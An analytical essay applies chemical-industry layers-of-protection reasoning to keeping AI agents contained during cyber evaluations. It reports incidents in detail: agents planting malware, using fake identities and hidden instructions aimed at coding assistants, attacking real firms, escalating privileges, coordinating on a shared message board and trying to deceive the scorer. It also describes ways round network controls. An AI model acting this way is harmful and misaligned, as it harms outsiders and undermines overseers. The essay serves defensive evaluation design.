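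Suppose such a failure could burst a vessel, and the plant has two layers of protection, an operator who responds to a separate alarm and a relief valve. The estimated accident frequency is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 10,000 years. In Kazarians and Busby's example of company targets, an accident with several deaths should happen no more than once in 100,000 years. The plant therefore needs another layer that fails at most one time in ten.

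The values are round numbers because the data behind them are rough. A corrected page of the 2001 textbook, issued by the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists published values for a relief valve ranging from 0.1 to 0.00001. The textbook uses 0.01 for screening, assuming the valve has been properly designed, inspected and maintained.

### What counts as a layer

Kazarians and Busby list seven conditions that a safeguard must meet before an analyst can include it. It must be independent of the initiating event and of every other layer, and it must be able to stop the accident by itself. It must also be testable and protected against unauthorised changes. The remaining conditions cover its maintenance, its consistency and the control of authorised changes.

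These conditions exclude some controls that evaluators might want to count. According to teaching slides from Purdue University, an operator counts as a layer only if there is an alarm at a post that is always staffed, the operator is trained to respond, and there are about 20 minutes before the situation becomes hazardous. An agent that finds an open route can send a harmful command within seconds, so on-call staff will rarely stop the first action, though they may limit what happens next. Searching transcripts after runs have finished protects only later runs.

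The condition about unauthorised changes is also more demanding in an evaluation than in a plant, where it mostly concerns employees who alter a setting without permission. The agent being evaluated may try to alter the setting, and OpenAI now advises organisations to assume that models may attack the control environment.

Independence between controls causes the most trouble. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) describes companies that counted one shutdown system, with two sensors and two valves, as two systems with one sensor and one valve each. This overstated the protection, because both halves depended on the same controller. An evaluator would make the same mistake by counting two traffic filters that read their rules from one file. Bridges and Dowell, who helped invent the method, also say an analyst should not count the same work group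 twice in one scenario. If the engineers who configured the sandbox also answer its alarms, a wrong belief about what the agent may do could defeat both layers.

The initiating event must also be independent of the layers. If the scenario begins with an agent ignoring its instructions, those instructions cannot count as a layer because they have already failed. An evaluator who measures how often agents go out of scope (beyond the systems and actions the evaluation authorises) has to note which rules were in the prompt, because the measured rate already includes their effect.

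When analysts estimate how often a layer fails, they also have to include anything nearby that could disable it. Bridges and colleagues describe relief valves that have a separate shut-off valve on the same pipe. Company studies found that the relief valve failed on demand between 0.1 and 2 percent of the time, while the shut-off valve, which was tagged to stay open, was wrongly closed about 1 to 4 percent of the time. Because the shut-off valve was often the bigger problem, the committee that wrote the industry guidelines told sites to assume a 10 percent failure probability for the whole arrangement until they had audited it or installed something more reliable. The equivalent for a traffic filter is an exception that someone added while fixing a fault and never removed.

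### Failures with a shared cause

Complete independence is rare, so engineers estimate how much of it is missing. The usual tool is the beta factor, written β, which is the share of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with others. If two layers each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail together is approximately

βp + [(1 − β)p]²

The first term is the probability that a shared cause defeats both layers at once, and the second is the probability that they fail separately at the same time. With p at 10 percent and no shared causes, the probability that both layers fail is 0.01. With β also at 10 percent, it is 0.01 + 0.0081, or about 0.018. This fairly small amount of dependence nearly doubles the risk, and the shared cause accounts for more than half of the total.

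Hauge, Hoem and colleagues looked for shared causes in about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (2015). They discussed failures with the operating staff and classified them as independent or dependent. For the main types of equipment, such as shutdown valves and gas detectors, they suggested beta factors between 11 and 20 percent. A 2013 industry handbook had used 5 to 7 percent for the same equipment. Some installations had no common-cause failures in a given category while others had many, so an average can be badly wrong for a particular site.

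According to exida's *The importance of considering common cause with redundant systems*, a widely used international standard gives beta factors of 1 to 10 percent for field equipment and 0.5 to 5 percent for programmable electronics. These figures describe groups of similar devices. A sandbox wall and a monitor are quite different, which should make shared technical faults less likely, but one team may configure both under the same deadline. A beta factor of 10 percent for two evaluation controls is therefore a guess, though a reasonable starting point.

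### An illustrative calculation

The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose an evaluator carries out 1,000 runs and agents try to act out of scope once in 8 percent of them, which gives 80 attempts. That rate is close to the one in AISI's own incident, where it found such behaviour in 10 of 122 runs. Each protective layer fails 10 percent of the time, the usual figure for a simple safeguard in a chemical plant. If the evaluator removes the route instead, there is a 1 percent chance that it is still open, which is the lower end of the range for the forgotten shut-off valves.

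| Arrangement | Average number of attempts that get through | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 8 | Over 99.9% |
| Two independent layers | 0.8 | 55% |
| Two layers, 10% shared causes | 1.4 | 77% |
| Route removed, 1% chance it is still open | 0.8 | 1% |

The two independent layers and the removed route let the same number of attempts through on average, but they fail in very different patterns. With the layers, an occasional attempt gets through, and more often than not at least one of the 80 does. With removal, nothing gets through in 99 cases out of 100, but in the remaining case all 80 attempts do, because no other layer is there to stop them.

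Like the removed route, barriers can let all 80 attempts through together. A monitor that misses one harmful action in ten lets about 8 of the 80 through in each evaluation. A filter that also has a 10 percent failure probability, because somebody accidentally leaves it off in one evaluation out of ten, lets all 80 through in that evaluation and none in the others. The 77 percent in the table assumes that shared causes of failure come and go between attempts. If they last for the whole evaluation, the two layers have a 1 percent chance of letting all 80 through, the same chance as with the removed route, and separate failures let through another 0.65 attempts on average. The exact match is a coincidence of the chosen numbers, but the example shows that adding a second barrier does not eliminate the worst case.

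How long a failure lasts depends on how soon someone finds it. Bridges and colleagues point out that multiplying the demand rate by the failure probability gives the wrong answer when a layer faces demands much more often than people test it. For a device with a failure probability of 1 percent, an annual test and ten demands a year, multiplying gives an accident every ten years. The better estimate is one every fifty years, because the device breaks down about that often and each breakdown causes about one accident. This correction works for a plant because an accident is hard to miss and the operators then repair the device. But an agent's attempts may leave no visible damage on the evaluator's side, so later runs can keep going through the same gap.

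Removal also looks worse if the evaluator is careless about checking. If there is a 4 percent chance that the route is still open, the average rises to 3.2 attempts, more than twice the figure for two imperfect layers. The two options have the same average when that chance is about 1.8 percent. Careless checking is a realistic possibility. The National Academies note that plants as built and maintained typically differ from their original designs, sometimes substantially. When Anthropic searched transcripts of its recent internal evaluations, it found sandbox misconfigurations that models had used, although none had led to the compromise of an outside system. Its guidance now calls for evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

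An evaluator could easily reduce the worst case by splitting the 1,000 runs into ten batches and checking the route again before each one. If every check has the same 1 percent error rate, the average stays at 0.8, but a typical failure lets through 8 attempts instead of 80. An alarm on outgoing traffic would help more. Removing the route makes this add-on control much simpler, because the environment should then have no outgoing traffic except calls to the model, and anything else can be flagged without working out what the agent is trying to do. If the alarm stops all the runs after the first attempt, and itself fails one time in ten, the average falls to about 0.09.

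### How far to trust the numbers

In practice, analyses of this kind have often been poor. After the Buncefield explosion, British fuel companies used the method to assess their protection against overfilled tanks. Chambers, Wilday and Turner (2009) received 15 of these studies from the regulator and examined seven in detail in *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill*. In most of them, some of the data were inappropriate or very uncertain. Some studies broke an initiating event into several steps and multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, which could make the event seem unrealistically rare. One applied a single risk limit of one in a million to safety, environmental and financial harm alike, without stating which outcome the limit referred to. Most of the studies did not test how errors in the inputs would change the result.

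Bridges and colleagues think that a typical input is uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. The errors do not reliably cancel out, because the same managers are responsible for maintaining all the layers, so a badly run site will probably have several inputs worse than the textbook values. They compare this with nuclear power, where licence applicants calculated that a reactor would melt down about once in a million years. After roughly 9,000 reactor-years there had been five publicly known meltdowns, several hundred times the predicted rate. The comparison is rough because it pools reactors built under very different rules, including Chernobyl's, but it is still a good reason to distrust very small numbers that come from multiplying the failure probabilities of many safeguards.

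With uncertainty that large, the difference between 0.8 and 1.4 attempts means little. Bridges and colleagues recommend using the method to compare ways of reducing risk, without relying on the absolute figures. In the example above, only the comparison between frequent small failures and a rare large one is still meaningful.

### A chemical does not search for gaps

All of this arithmetic comes from the chemical industry, where hazards do not look for ways around safeguards. An agent that meets a blocked connection may look for another, and cyber evaluations reward it for doing so. Anthropic observes that these evaluations create selection pressure towards persistence and creativity in getting around obstacles, and that evaluators run them many thousands of times.

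When an agent can keep trying, a filter's miss rate per request understates the chance that a harmful request gets through. If a filter misses one harmful request in ten, and the misses are independent, an agent that makes ten different harmful requests in a run has a 65 percent chance of getting at least one through. If the filter ends the run at the first request it catches, the agent gets through only when its first request is missed, so the chance is 10 percent. Ending the run is therefore far more protective than blocking the request and letting the agent continue. The classifier Anthropic built for its own evaluations blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

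Runs are not independent of one another either, because they use copies of the same model. A gap that one copy can find is probably within reach of many others. If the agents can also write to a shared store, one agent's discovery can become available to all of them, as happened at OpenAI. The formula's β then grows during the evaluation. Having no shared store removes a route. It also helps preserve the independence that the other layers need, which is a second reason to classify it as an inherent measure.

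Agents also improve, whereas the gas a relief valve has to release stays the same, even if the valve corrodes over the years. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on AISI's simulated corporate network doubled from one version to the next. An unchanged sandbox that contained the earlier version might not contain the later one.

The contrast is not absolute, because a chemical can damage its own containment, as the corrosion at Bhopal showed. Engineers allow for this by rating equipment's reliability in the conditions where it is used. Bridges and colleagues note that a relief valve's reliability in clean gas is very different from its reliability in acid. Similarly, an evaluator could rate a barrier separately for each model.

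Getting the rating is difficult. Manufacturers can test a pressure vessel at 130 or 150 percent of the pressure at which its relief valve opens because they can calculate that pressure in advance. An evaluator runs a dangerous-capability test because the model's ability is unknown, and in a cyber evaluation that ability includes breaking through barriers. Anthropic's answer is to have the model under test attack the sandbox first, without internet access, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is probably the closest equivalent to a pressure test, but a model that fails to escape in these attempts may still find a way out during the thousands of runs that follow.

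A barrier's failure probability is therefore at best a measurement of one model at one time. The evaluator has to repeat the measurement for each new model and should expect the probability to rise. Using several barriers still helps. OpenAI concluded the same from its incident and called for multiple overlapping and independent controls, none of them assumed to be fully robust. But the benefit will be smaller than multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities suggests, because an agent that gets past one barrier is more likely than average to get past the next.

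Removal holds up better as models improve, because the chance that a known route is still open depends mainly on the evaluator's care. If the evaluator has made a mistake, though, a searching agent will probably find it. A faulty valve in a plant, by contrast, can go years without causing an accident because nothing happens to put pressure on it.

The estimate also covers only the routes the evaluator thought of. A stronger model may discover that it can pass messages to the outside through a service everyone considered harmless. After closing the direct connection, an evaluator still has to check what each remaining service can reach, and check again before testing a more capable model.

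## Internet access, granted or left open by mistake

The most direct route out of an evaluation environment is an ordinary internet connection. In July 2026 AISI gave its agents one on purpose, and some of them used it against real people. Agents running Anthropic and OpenAI models also reached the internet during tests in environments from Irregular, a private testing company. That connection was a mistake, and the people in charge of the tests believed the agents had no internet access.

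### AISI's July 2026 incident

AISI was comparing two versions of a cyber range called "Doing Life". In the harder version, the agent has to break into the target network instead of starting inside it (Pignati, 2026, *Not an Isolated Case*). Each agent worked from a virtual machine running Kali Linux, an operating system that comes with hacking tools, until it solved the challenge or used up its budget. AISI carried out 122 runs with seven models, including 43 with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI had turned on internet access and disabled the developers' cyber classifiers.

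The agents had to compromise three connected simulated environments and retrieve a final flag. OpenAI (2026) stated that the prompt listed the networks they could attack and named several systems as out of scope, but did not specify how they could use the internet. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* points out that the network did not enforce the prompt's limits either. An agent could reach a stranger's website as easily as a library of software tools.

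AISI identified 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet between 25 and 28 July (technical report INC-2026-07-28-01, quoted at length in Willison 2026). They came from 10 of the 122 runs (8 percent), but the rate differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs (about one in five), while GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35. The nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, because some agents picked up accounts that others had left behind.

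The most serious run lasted more than 30 hours. A Mythos 5 agent could not find a way into the simulated network, so it searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for words connected with the range. It found a real project that contained one of them and wrongly concluded that the people behind such projects were part of the exercise. It then proposed a code change containing hidden malware to one such project, expecting the simulated target to pick it up.

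The agent tried to get the change accepted by creating a second account to vouch for it, writing to two developers under invented identities, and leaving hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages. A suspicious user ran the code inside an isolated container, which briefly gave the agent control of it. According to SC Media, an outsider named Sinan Can Demir warned the project's maintainer about the malware, and the agent tried to hide what it had done and used its second account to discredit Demir. The maintainer refused the change.

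Another Mythos 5 agent created 145 code repositories on GitHub, and code from them ran in at least 53 containers belonging to GitHub's automatic update service, according to Chaos Labs. That service is designed to run untrusted code in isolation, so this did not compromise GitHub itself. The agent also left an access token, which works like a password, on a public page. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used one of its repositories as a message board. The GPT-5.6 Sol agent also found the token. AISI had kept the runs separate on its own machines, but agents with an open internet connection can share information through any public website that accepts posts.

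AISI found no resulting real-world harm. It attributed this partly to the caution of outsiders, and wrote that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. Earlier versions of the malware could have compromised developers or users if the maintainer had accepted them. Pignati notes that GitHub's sign-up checks and its hold on newcomers' contributions also slowed the agent. None of these safeguards would count in a layer of protection analysis, because AISI did not maintain them, had not tested them for this purpose and could not ensure they would stay in place.

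### Why the connection was on

AISI wanted realistic conditions and a way for its agents to download tools. The alternative is to supply the tools in advance, but Pignati reports the objection that a fixed set might reveal the intended solution or make the model look less capable than it is.

This is a good argument against a small toolkit, because a single program for attacking one kind of database is a large hint. It is a weak argument against a full internal copy of the public package libraries, like OpenAI's, since a library of that size contains almost no hint.

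An agent could also solve both versions of the range without using the open internet. Realism is a better reason for the connection, but a limited one. A human attacker might go online to deceive the target's employees, whereas a simulated company has no real employees, so anyone AISI's agents could contact online was an outsider. Much of the access was therefore unnecessary, like the methyl isocyanate stored at Bhopal.

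Opinions differ on how reasonable the decision was. Willison was most surprised that AISI had run the agents without any network sandboxing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the experiment was "good science and reasonable practice", but he had a reservation about the lack of purpose-built monitoring. AISI noted that such settings had been common in evaluations of frontier models. The practice may well have been reasonable for the models that existed when it developed.

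AISI wrote that it had judged the trade-off acceptable for earlier generations of models but "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". This could easily happen because an evaluator can reuse the same range, virtual machine and connection for a new model, so nothing in the environment prompts a review.

Chemical companies learned from Flixborough to review modifications, and the American workplace standard of 1992 requires a procedure for managing them. By the same logic, a new model is a modification even if the evaluator changes nothing else, just as a plant would have to review its pipes before running a more reactive chemical through them. Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack on AISI's simulated corporate network in the spring, which could have prompted a review.

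The old judgement presumably relied on the assumptions that models lacked the skill to do much damage online and that their training would keep them from trying. AISI acknowledged the second assumption when it explained that it had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction. Mythos 5 is not unique in this respect. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in simulated cybersecurity challenges, six of eight recent models sometimes tried to deliver malicious code to people outside the exercise.

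AISI already had fine-grained network controls in all its evaluations except its cyber ranges, so the agents tasked with breaking into systems had the least restricted connection. It is now adding these controls to the ranges. An evaluator could also make each approval expire, so that permission to connect applies to one named model and lapses when the next one arrives. Järviniemi and colleagues at AISI studied the incident as a failure of alignment, but still considered it essential to harden environments so that models could not act out of scope even if they tried.

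### Harm without hacking

An agent can cause trouble on a live website without breaking into anything. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them belonging to US government agencies. Claude submitted real forms and worked around sites' restrictions, according to Southern (2026) in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam.

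Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, including those in which nothing had gone wrong. The police case helps explain why the measure was so broad. Anyone may fill in a form for tips, so a filter for attacks would not have flagged the request. Haiku is Anthropic's line of small, cheap models, so keeping only the most capable models offline would not have helped either. Removing the connection works without anyone having to predict which websites accept input that matters.

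### Connections that nobody knew about

Anthropic discovered the mistakes in Irregular's environments while searching its past evaluations for agents that had reached the internet. It began the search after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three incidents in six runs. Anthropic added another in September, bringing the total to four incidents in seven runs. All four happened in capture-the-flag tests Irregular had built, and every prompt stated that Claude had no internet access.

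- In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.
- Four runs of Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. They obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Anthropic's September account adds that the model deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library of Python software, for the fictional company to install. Fifteen outside machines installed it in the hour or so before PyPI removed it. The agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
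- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic also revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it described them as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, since the prompts had told the models they were offline. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as simulated, despite considerable evidence that it was real. The revision affects how far an evaluator can rely on an agent's restraint, but it doesn't change the account of how the agents got online. Anthropic still believes the incidents would not have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended.

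Anthropic first searched 141,006 runs in which it believed Claude could have got online, but later found another set that also had internet access. Evidently it had no reliable list of which environments were connected. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other cases as serious. Testing the connection before each evaluation would have taken far less work.

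Anthropic's figure of six runs in 141,006 doesn't measure how often connected agents attack outsiders, because Anthropic counted runs that might have had internet access, and many may have had none. All 122 of AISI's runs were connected, and 10 went out of scope. That rate doesn't apply to evaluations in general either, because the task was hard and a mistake in the prompt sometimes made it impossible to complete as written.

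OpenAI learned of its own case from Irregular on 29 July. The models' prompt also stated that there was no internet access, and in one test the fictional target's name again matched a real domain. According to OpenAI, the model apparently used a basic security weakness to break into the real website, then found and used credentials to operate it. Meta disclosed a similar case in August. Scientific American reports that a testing error had given one of Meta's models internet access and that the model exploited a vulnerability at another company.

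### One mistaken belief, several missing safeguards

Anthropic attributed the open connection to a misunderstanding with Irregular. Both companies thought they had removed the hazard until Anthropic's search in July, but the January incident shows that at least one environment was open months earlier.

The belief that the environment was sealed also weakened the other protections for outsiders. Anthropic ran the models without its usual misuse filters, which it considers safe only if the environment contains the agent. It set no limits on where the agents could look for the flag. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward. The scenario's designers had little reason to check whether a fictional company's name was already in use. All of these choices are defensible in a sealed environment. The prompt repeated the mistake,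 which gave the agent a reason to treat real websites as part of the simulation.

This is an unusually clear case of common-cause failure. It resembles Bhopal, where the scrubber went on standby although the danger remained. People who wrongly think they have removed a hazard may be worse off than people who know they still have it, because the first group also removes the safeguards. Knowing about a hazard is not enough, however, since AISI knew that its agents were online and still had no monitor built to watch them.

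Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together incidents with different causes. In his view, "the common failure was that they weren't being monitored". Both kinds of environment did lack monitoring, but they would have needed very different monitors.

In Irregular's environments, a simple alarm on outgoing traffic could have caught the January incident. At AISI, downloads were legitimate and the task was hacking, so an alarm on every outside connection would have sounded constantly. The monitor would have had to distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones, and Pignati notes that the two look alike from the outside. An evaluator who intends an environment to have no internet connection therefore has less excuse for not monitoring its traffic.

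Someone also has to be responsible for checking that the environment is isolated. If one company builds the environment and another supplies the model and the prompt, each can assume that the other has checked. OpenAI announced a review of how it agrees scope, isolation, credential handling and stop conditions with outside testers. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, Irregular promises a white paper on running cyber evaluations securely. Written agreements should help, but it would be safer still for both companies to run the connection test, each with its own tools, so that the second test doesn't depend on the first company's assumptions.

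### Four levels of access

An evaluator can choose full internet access, an allowlist (a list of the only destinations the environment may contact), a stored copy of selected pages, or no access at all. The table compares these options against three of the attacks, assuming that the controls work as intended and that the allowlist includes GitHub and PyPI, since agents get many of their tools there.

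| Connection | Malware offered to a GitHub project | Malicious package on PyPI | Attack on the company with the matching name | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Possible | Possible | Possible | A monitor recognises the action and stops it in time |
| Allowlist | Possible | Harder, because the agent needed an outside email account | Blocked | Nobody can do harm through a listed site |
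| Stored copy | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | The server never fetches anything from the live web |
| No route | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Nobody has left a route open or reopened one |

When a run has full internet access, the evaluator can't check that access is blocked, so the check beforehand has to establish that the monitor works and that the run ends when it should. One way to do this is to have a test agent contact a server that the evaluator owns but has declared out of scope. Anthropic now decides case by case whether outside evaluations of its unreleased models may use the internet, based on whether the evaluator can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope, a standard that AISI's July evaluation would not have met.

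An allowlist would have protected the company with the matching name, because nobody would have put it on the list. It is much less effective against the more elaborate attacks, because GitHub and PyPI, which supply tools, also accept uploads from anyone with an account. The Mythos 5 agent in Anthropic's test spent most of its run trying to get a PyPI account and needed an outside email address to register, so a strict list might have stopped it at that step. At AISI, agents found a working GitHub token on a public page, so they did not need an email address.

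The evaluator can add a filter that permits downloads and blocks uploads. Because web traffic is encrypted, such a filter usually has to decrypt each request, inspect it and re-encrypt it using its own certificate. The additional unfamiliar certificates could make an agent doubt that the internet it sees is real. Mythos 5 took certificates it did not recognise as a sign that the real PyPI was simulated. An agent can also send information out through a permitted download by putting it in the address it requests.

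Allowlists also allow access to more than they seem to. A site added for one task can stay on the list for the next. A large hosting company may serve thousands of unrelated websites from the same IP addresses, so a list of those addresses allows access to all of them. Before a run, the evaluator can check that a listed site loads, that an unlisted server the evaluator controls does not, and that posting to a listed site fails. Without these checks, staff are likely to notice only when a listed site doesn't load, because that stops the evaluation from working.

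Evaluators can let agents read online material without contacting anyone by saving the documentation, software packages and web pages that a task might need and serving them from inside the environment. If an agent submits a form on a saved page, nobody receives it. The main danger is a server that looks like a stored copy but fetches missing pages from the live web, because those requests can carry the agent's input to outsiders. To test for this, the evaluator can use the agent's machine to request a page that is on the evaluator's own outside server but not in the copy. The machine should get an error, and the outside server should have no record of the request.

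The contents of the copy also need checking. Saved pages may include published solutions to the challenge, or real passwords that somebody left in public code. Those passwords are fairly harmless while the environment is sealed, but the agent could use them if a route to the internet turns out to be open. The copy may also lack something the task requires, and Anthropic warns that agents are more likely to leave the intended scope when they can't complete a task. Someone should therefore solve the challenge beforehand using only the copy.

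With no route to the internet, an agent can reach only the machines inside the environment. METR's default comes close to this, but it also lets a sandbox use a DNS service, which translates names into network addresses. DNS is easy to overlook, yet if the service forwards unfamiliar names to the public internet, an agent can send out small amounts of data by including them in the names it looks up. A service that answers only for names inside the environment avoids this.

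### Checking that a route is closed

Evaluators need to test for internet access from every machine in the environment, including the targets, because the agent's task is to break into them. They should also test with every password and key in the scenario. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 reached the internet at about its thirtieth action, using credentials it had found inside the task. A connection test from its starting machine, without those credentials, might have found nothing wrong. The tests should also cover both of the internet's addressing systems, IPv4 and IPv6, since an administrator can block one and forget the other.

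A failed connection doesn't by itself prove that the environment is cut off from the internet, because the address may be mistyped or the receiving server may be down. The evaluator can rule out these explanations by running the same test from a machine with a working connection, where it should succeed. The evaluator can also check the receiving server's log, because a message can get out even if no reply comes back.

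Models can look for routes that a fixed test leaves out. AISI used frontier models to search its own cloud infrastructure for misconfigurations and found some within a limited time. Methods that took more human work, such as building an automated test or steering the models during the search, gave more conclusive results. This is a reason to use models in addition to a fixed test, because a fixed test runs the same checks every time, while a model that finds nothing may not have looked in the right place.

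AISI introduced SandboxEscapeBench in March 2026 to measure whether agents can break out of their sandboxes. But none of the Claude models in Irregular's environments had to break through a barrier to get online, so a good result on such a benchmark would not have protected anyone.

Anthropic tells evaluators to verify the configuration before every evaluation. The software that launches the runs can do this automatically and block a run if any test connection to the internet succeeds. Long runs need repeated checks because somebody could change a firewall rule while the agent is working. The seven runs in Anthropic's incidents lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

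The test can be wrong, so a second block in a different place is worth having. Anthropic has set its own computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. A mistake in one sandbox's settings should then not be enough to put an agent online, provided the two blocks do not take their rules from the same file. Anthropic's block does not cover environments that run on an outside tester's machines, so the tester needs an equivalent one there.

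Evaluators can also reduce the harm from a route they have missed. Internet standards reserve some domain endings, such as ".test" and ".example", so that nobody can register names that use them. A fictional company with such a domain name can't have a real counterpart online. If the name would look too artificial, the evaluator can register a realistic one before using it. Either precaution would have prevented the confusion over names in the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, though not the PyPI attack.

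All these tests check whether a machine in the environment can connect to the internet itself. Even if it can't, an agent may be able to reach the internet by having an internal server make the connection, as OpenAI's agents did with the package server.

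## Shared services that agents can write to

OpenAI ran that package server to supply agents with software. A single task may need dozens of packages, and thousands of runs need the same ones. If every sandbox downloaded them from public libraries, each would need an outside connection, and runs would fail whenever a library was slow or unavailable. A shared internal server avoids both problems. OpenAI's web cache was also shared. Many runs logged in to the package server with the same credential, which is simpler than managing thousands of separate ones.

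A shared service can undo a sandbox's isolation in two ways. If agents can write to it, one run can leave something there for another. If it has an outside connection, it can become an indirect route, which is a path to the outside through a service the agent is allowed to use. A service can have only one of these properties, but OpenAI's package server had both.

### Why a package store accepts writes

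The server ran Artifactory, a commercial package proxy and cache from JFrog. When an agent asks for a package, Artifactory looks for a stored copy. If it has none, it fetches the package from a public library, stores a copy and passes it on. The next agent that asks for that package gets the stored copy.

An agent that requests a new package therefore also adds to the store. In JFrog's Artifactory, the "Read" permission covers only packages that the store already holds, and fetching a new one requires "Deploy/Cache", the permission to write to the cache. *ARTIFACTORY*, a JFrog support article (Sharif, 2024), describes a user with only "Read" permission who could download a file that an administrator had already fetched but got an error when requesting a new one. With "Deploy/Cache" added, the user's downloads worked.

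Fetching packages on demand creates both hazards, because the server needs an outside connection and the agents normally need permission to write to it. An evaluator who chose this method for convenience might not notice either hazard, especially because the server is there to keep the agents off the internet. In its first public account of the incident, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated" and described the package server as its only network access.

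### From a stray file to a message board

According to OpenAI, an agent first wrote an arbitrary file to Artifactory on 20 April 2026. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not open without internet access. It tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch them, and the attempt left another file on the server.

Four days later, an agent in a different training run needed a protein database file that was missing. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and left a note on Artifactory asking for it. On 13 May, other agents found notes like this one and began adding their own, using the shared credential that OpenAI had given them for installing packages.

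By 26 May, partly using information from the notes, agents had found a flaw that let them make Artifactory send requests to the internet for them. An internal team noticed some of this activity at the time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not know what the notes meant.

Artifactory was not the only shared service through which agents could act on outside systems. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated project used the web cache to reach Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They found six users' access tokens exposed online, used them to create a repository, and set up a small relay for passing on web requests. OpenAI has found no connection between this and the later attack.

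By 17 June, the agents were also exchanging messages on a second Artifactory server. On 26 June, agents working on the ExploitGym test used another flaw to turn the shared credential into an administrator's, and they were soon running their own commands on the server. Their activity overloaded the server, and it went down late on 4 July.

### The July rebuild

OpenAI took the server offline on 5 July and started a fresh installation early the next day. It removed the common credential from new runs, blocked the part of Artifactory that had given agents administrator rights, and restricted the kinds of requests agents could send. The rebuild also erased the notes. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect. But many runs still shared one Artifactory server, which still had an outside connection. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

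Just after midnight Greenwich time on 8 July, about 47 hours after the new server came online, agents got back on the internet. They used a different flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog had known about. That afternoon, an agent discovered that it could create folders on the server. About seven hours later, after concluding that its task was impossible, it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Other agents soon did the same.

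This time the agents needed no credential, because the server let them create folders without logging in. Removing the shared credential had evidently left write permission in place. Agents still had to install packages, so the server was presumably granting write permission to anyone who could connect.

On 9 July an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet from there. OpenAI's network controls blocked the direct connection, so the agent went through Artifactory instead. A stronger barrier around the sandbox would have made little difference, because the sandbox had to let package requests through.

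The agents guessed that Hugging Face might hold material related to ExploitGym. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and posted them to the message board. The next day agents uploaded a specially built dataset that made Hugging Face's servers reveal internal secrets, and then got the servers to run commands. Within 13 hours of the first command, they had administrator-level access to several clusters, or groups of linked machines. In all, they ran code on 41 of the company's production workers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the intrusion to its own agents until 20 July.

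Material that agents left on the package server also remained there after their run ended. On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory uses to sign administrator credentials. Six days later, agents based on a different model in a separate evaluation found the key material, and code for using it, in a part of the cache that anyone could read. They used it to become administrators again.

### About 1,200 agents on one board

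*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what happened on the board. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them used the board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 percent of these ran an internal research model, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

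Three hours after the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages to the board, not counting files. The agents had no built-in tool for sharing files, so they cut each file into pieces and put each piece in the name of a separate entry. They later set up mailboxes and a way of signing messages to prevent impersonation.

An agent's work normally ends when its budget runs out, but the board let some work continue. The agent that had started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents also left scripts that would report to the board after the agents had stopped running, when the scoring program read their answers. One of these reports revealed part of the command that started the scoring program. Other agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs and benefit only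 the others.

None of this raised the agents' scores. Greenblatt (2026) wrote that within four hours the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags, which gave them a universal way to cheat. They didn't rely on it, because they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to deceive the scorer.

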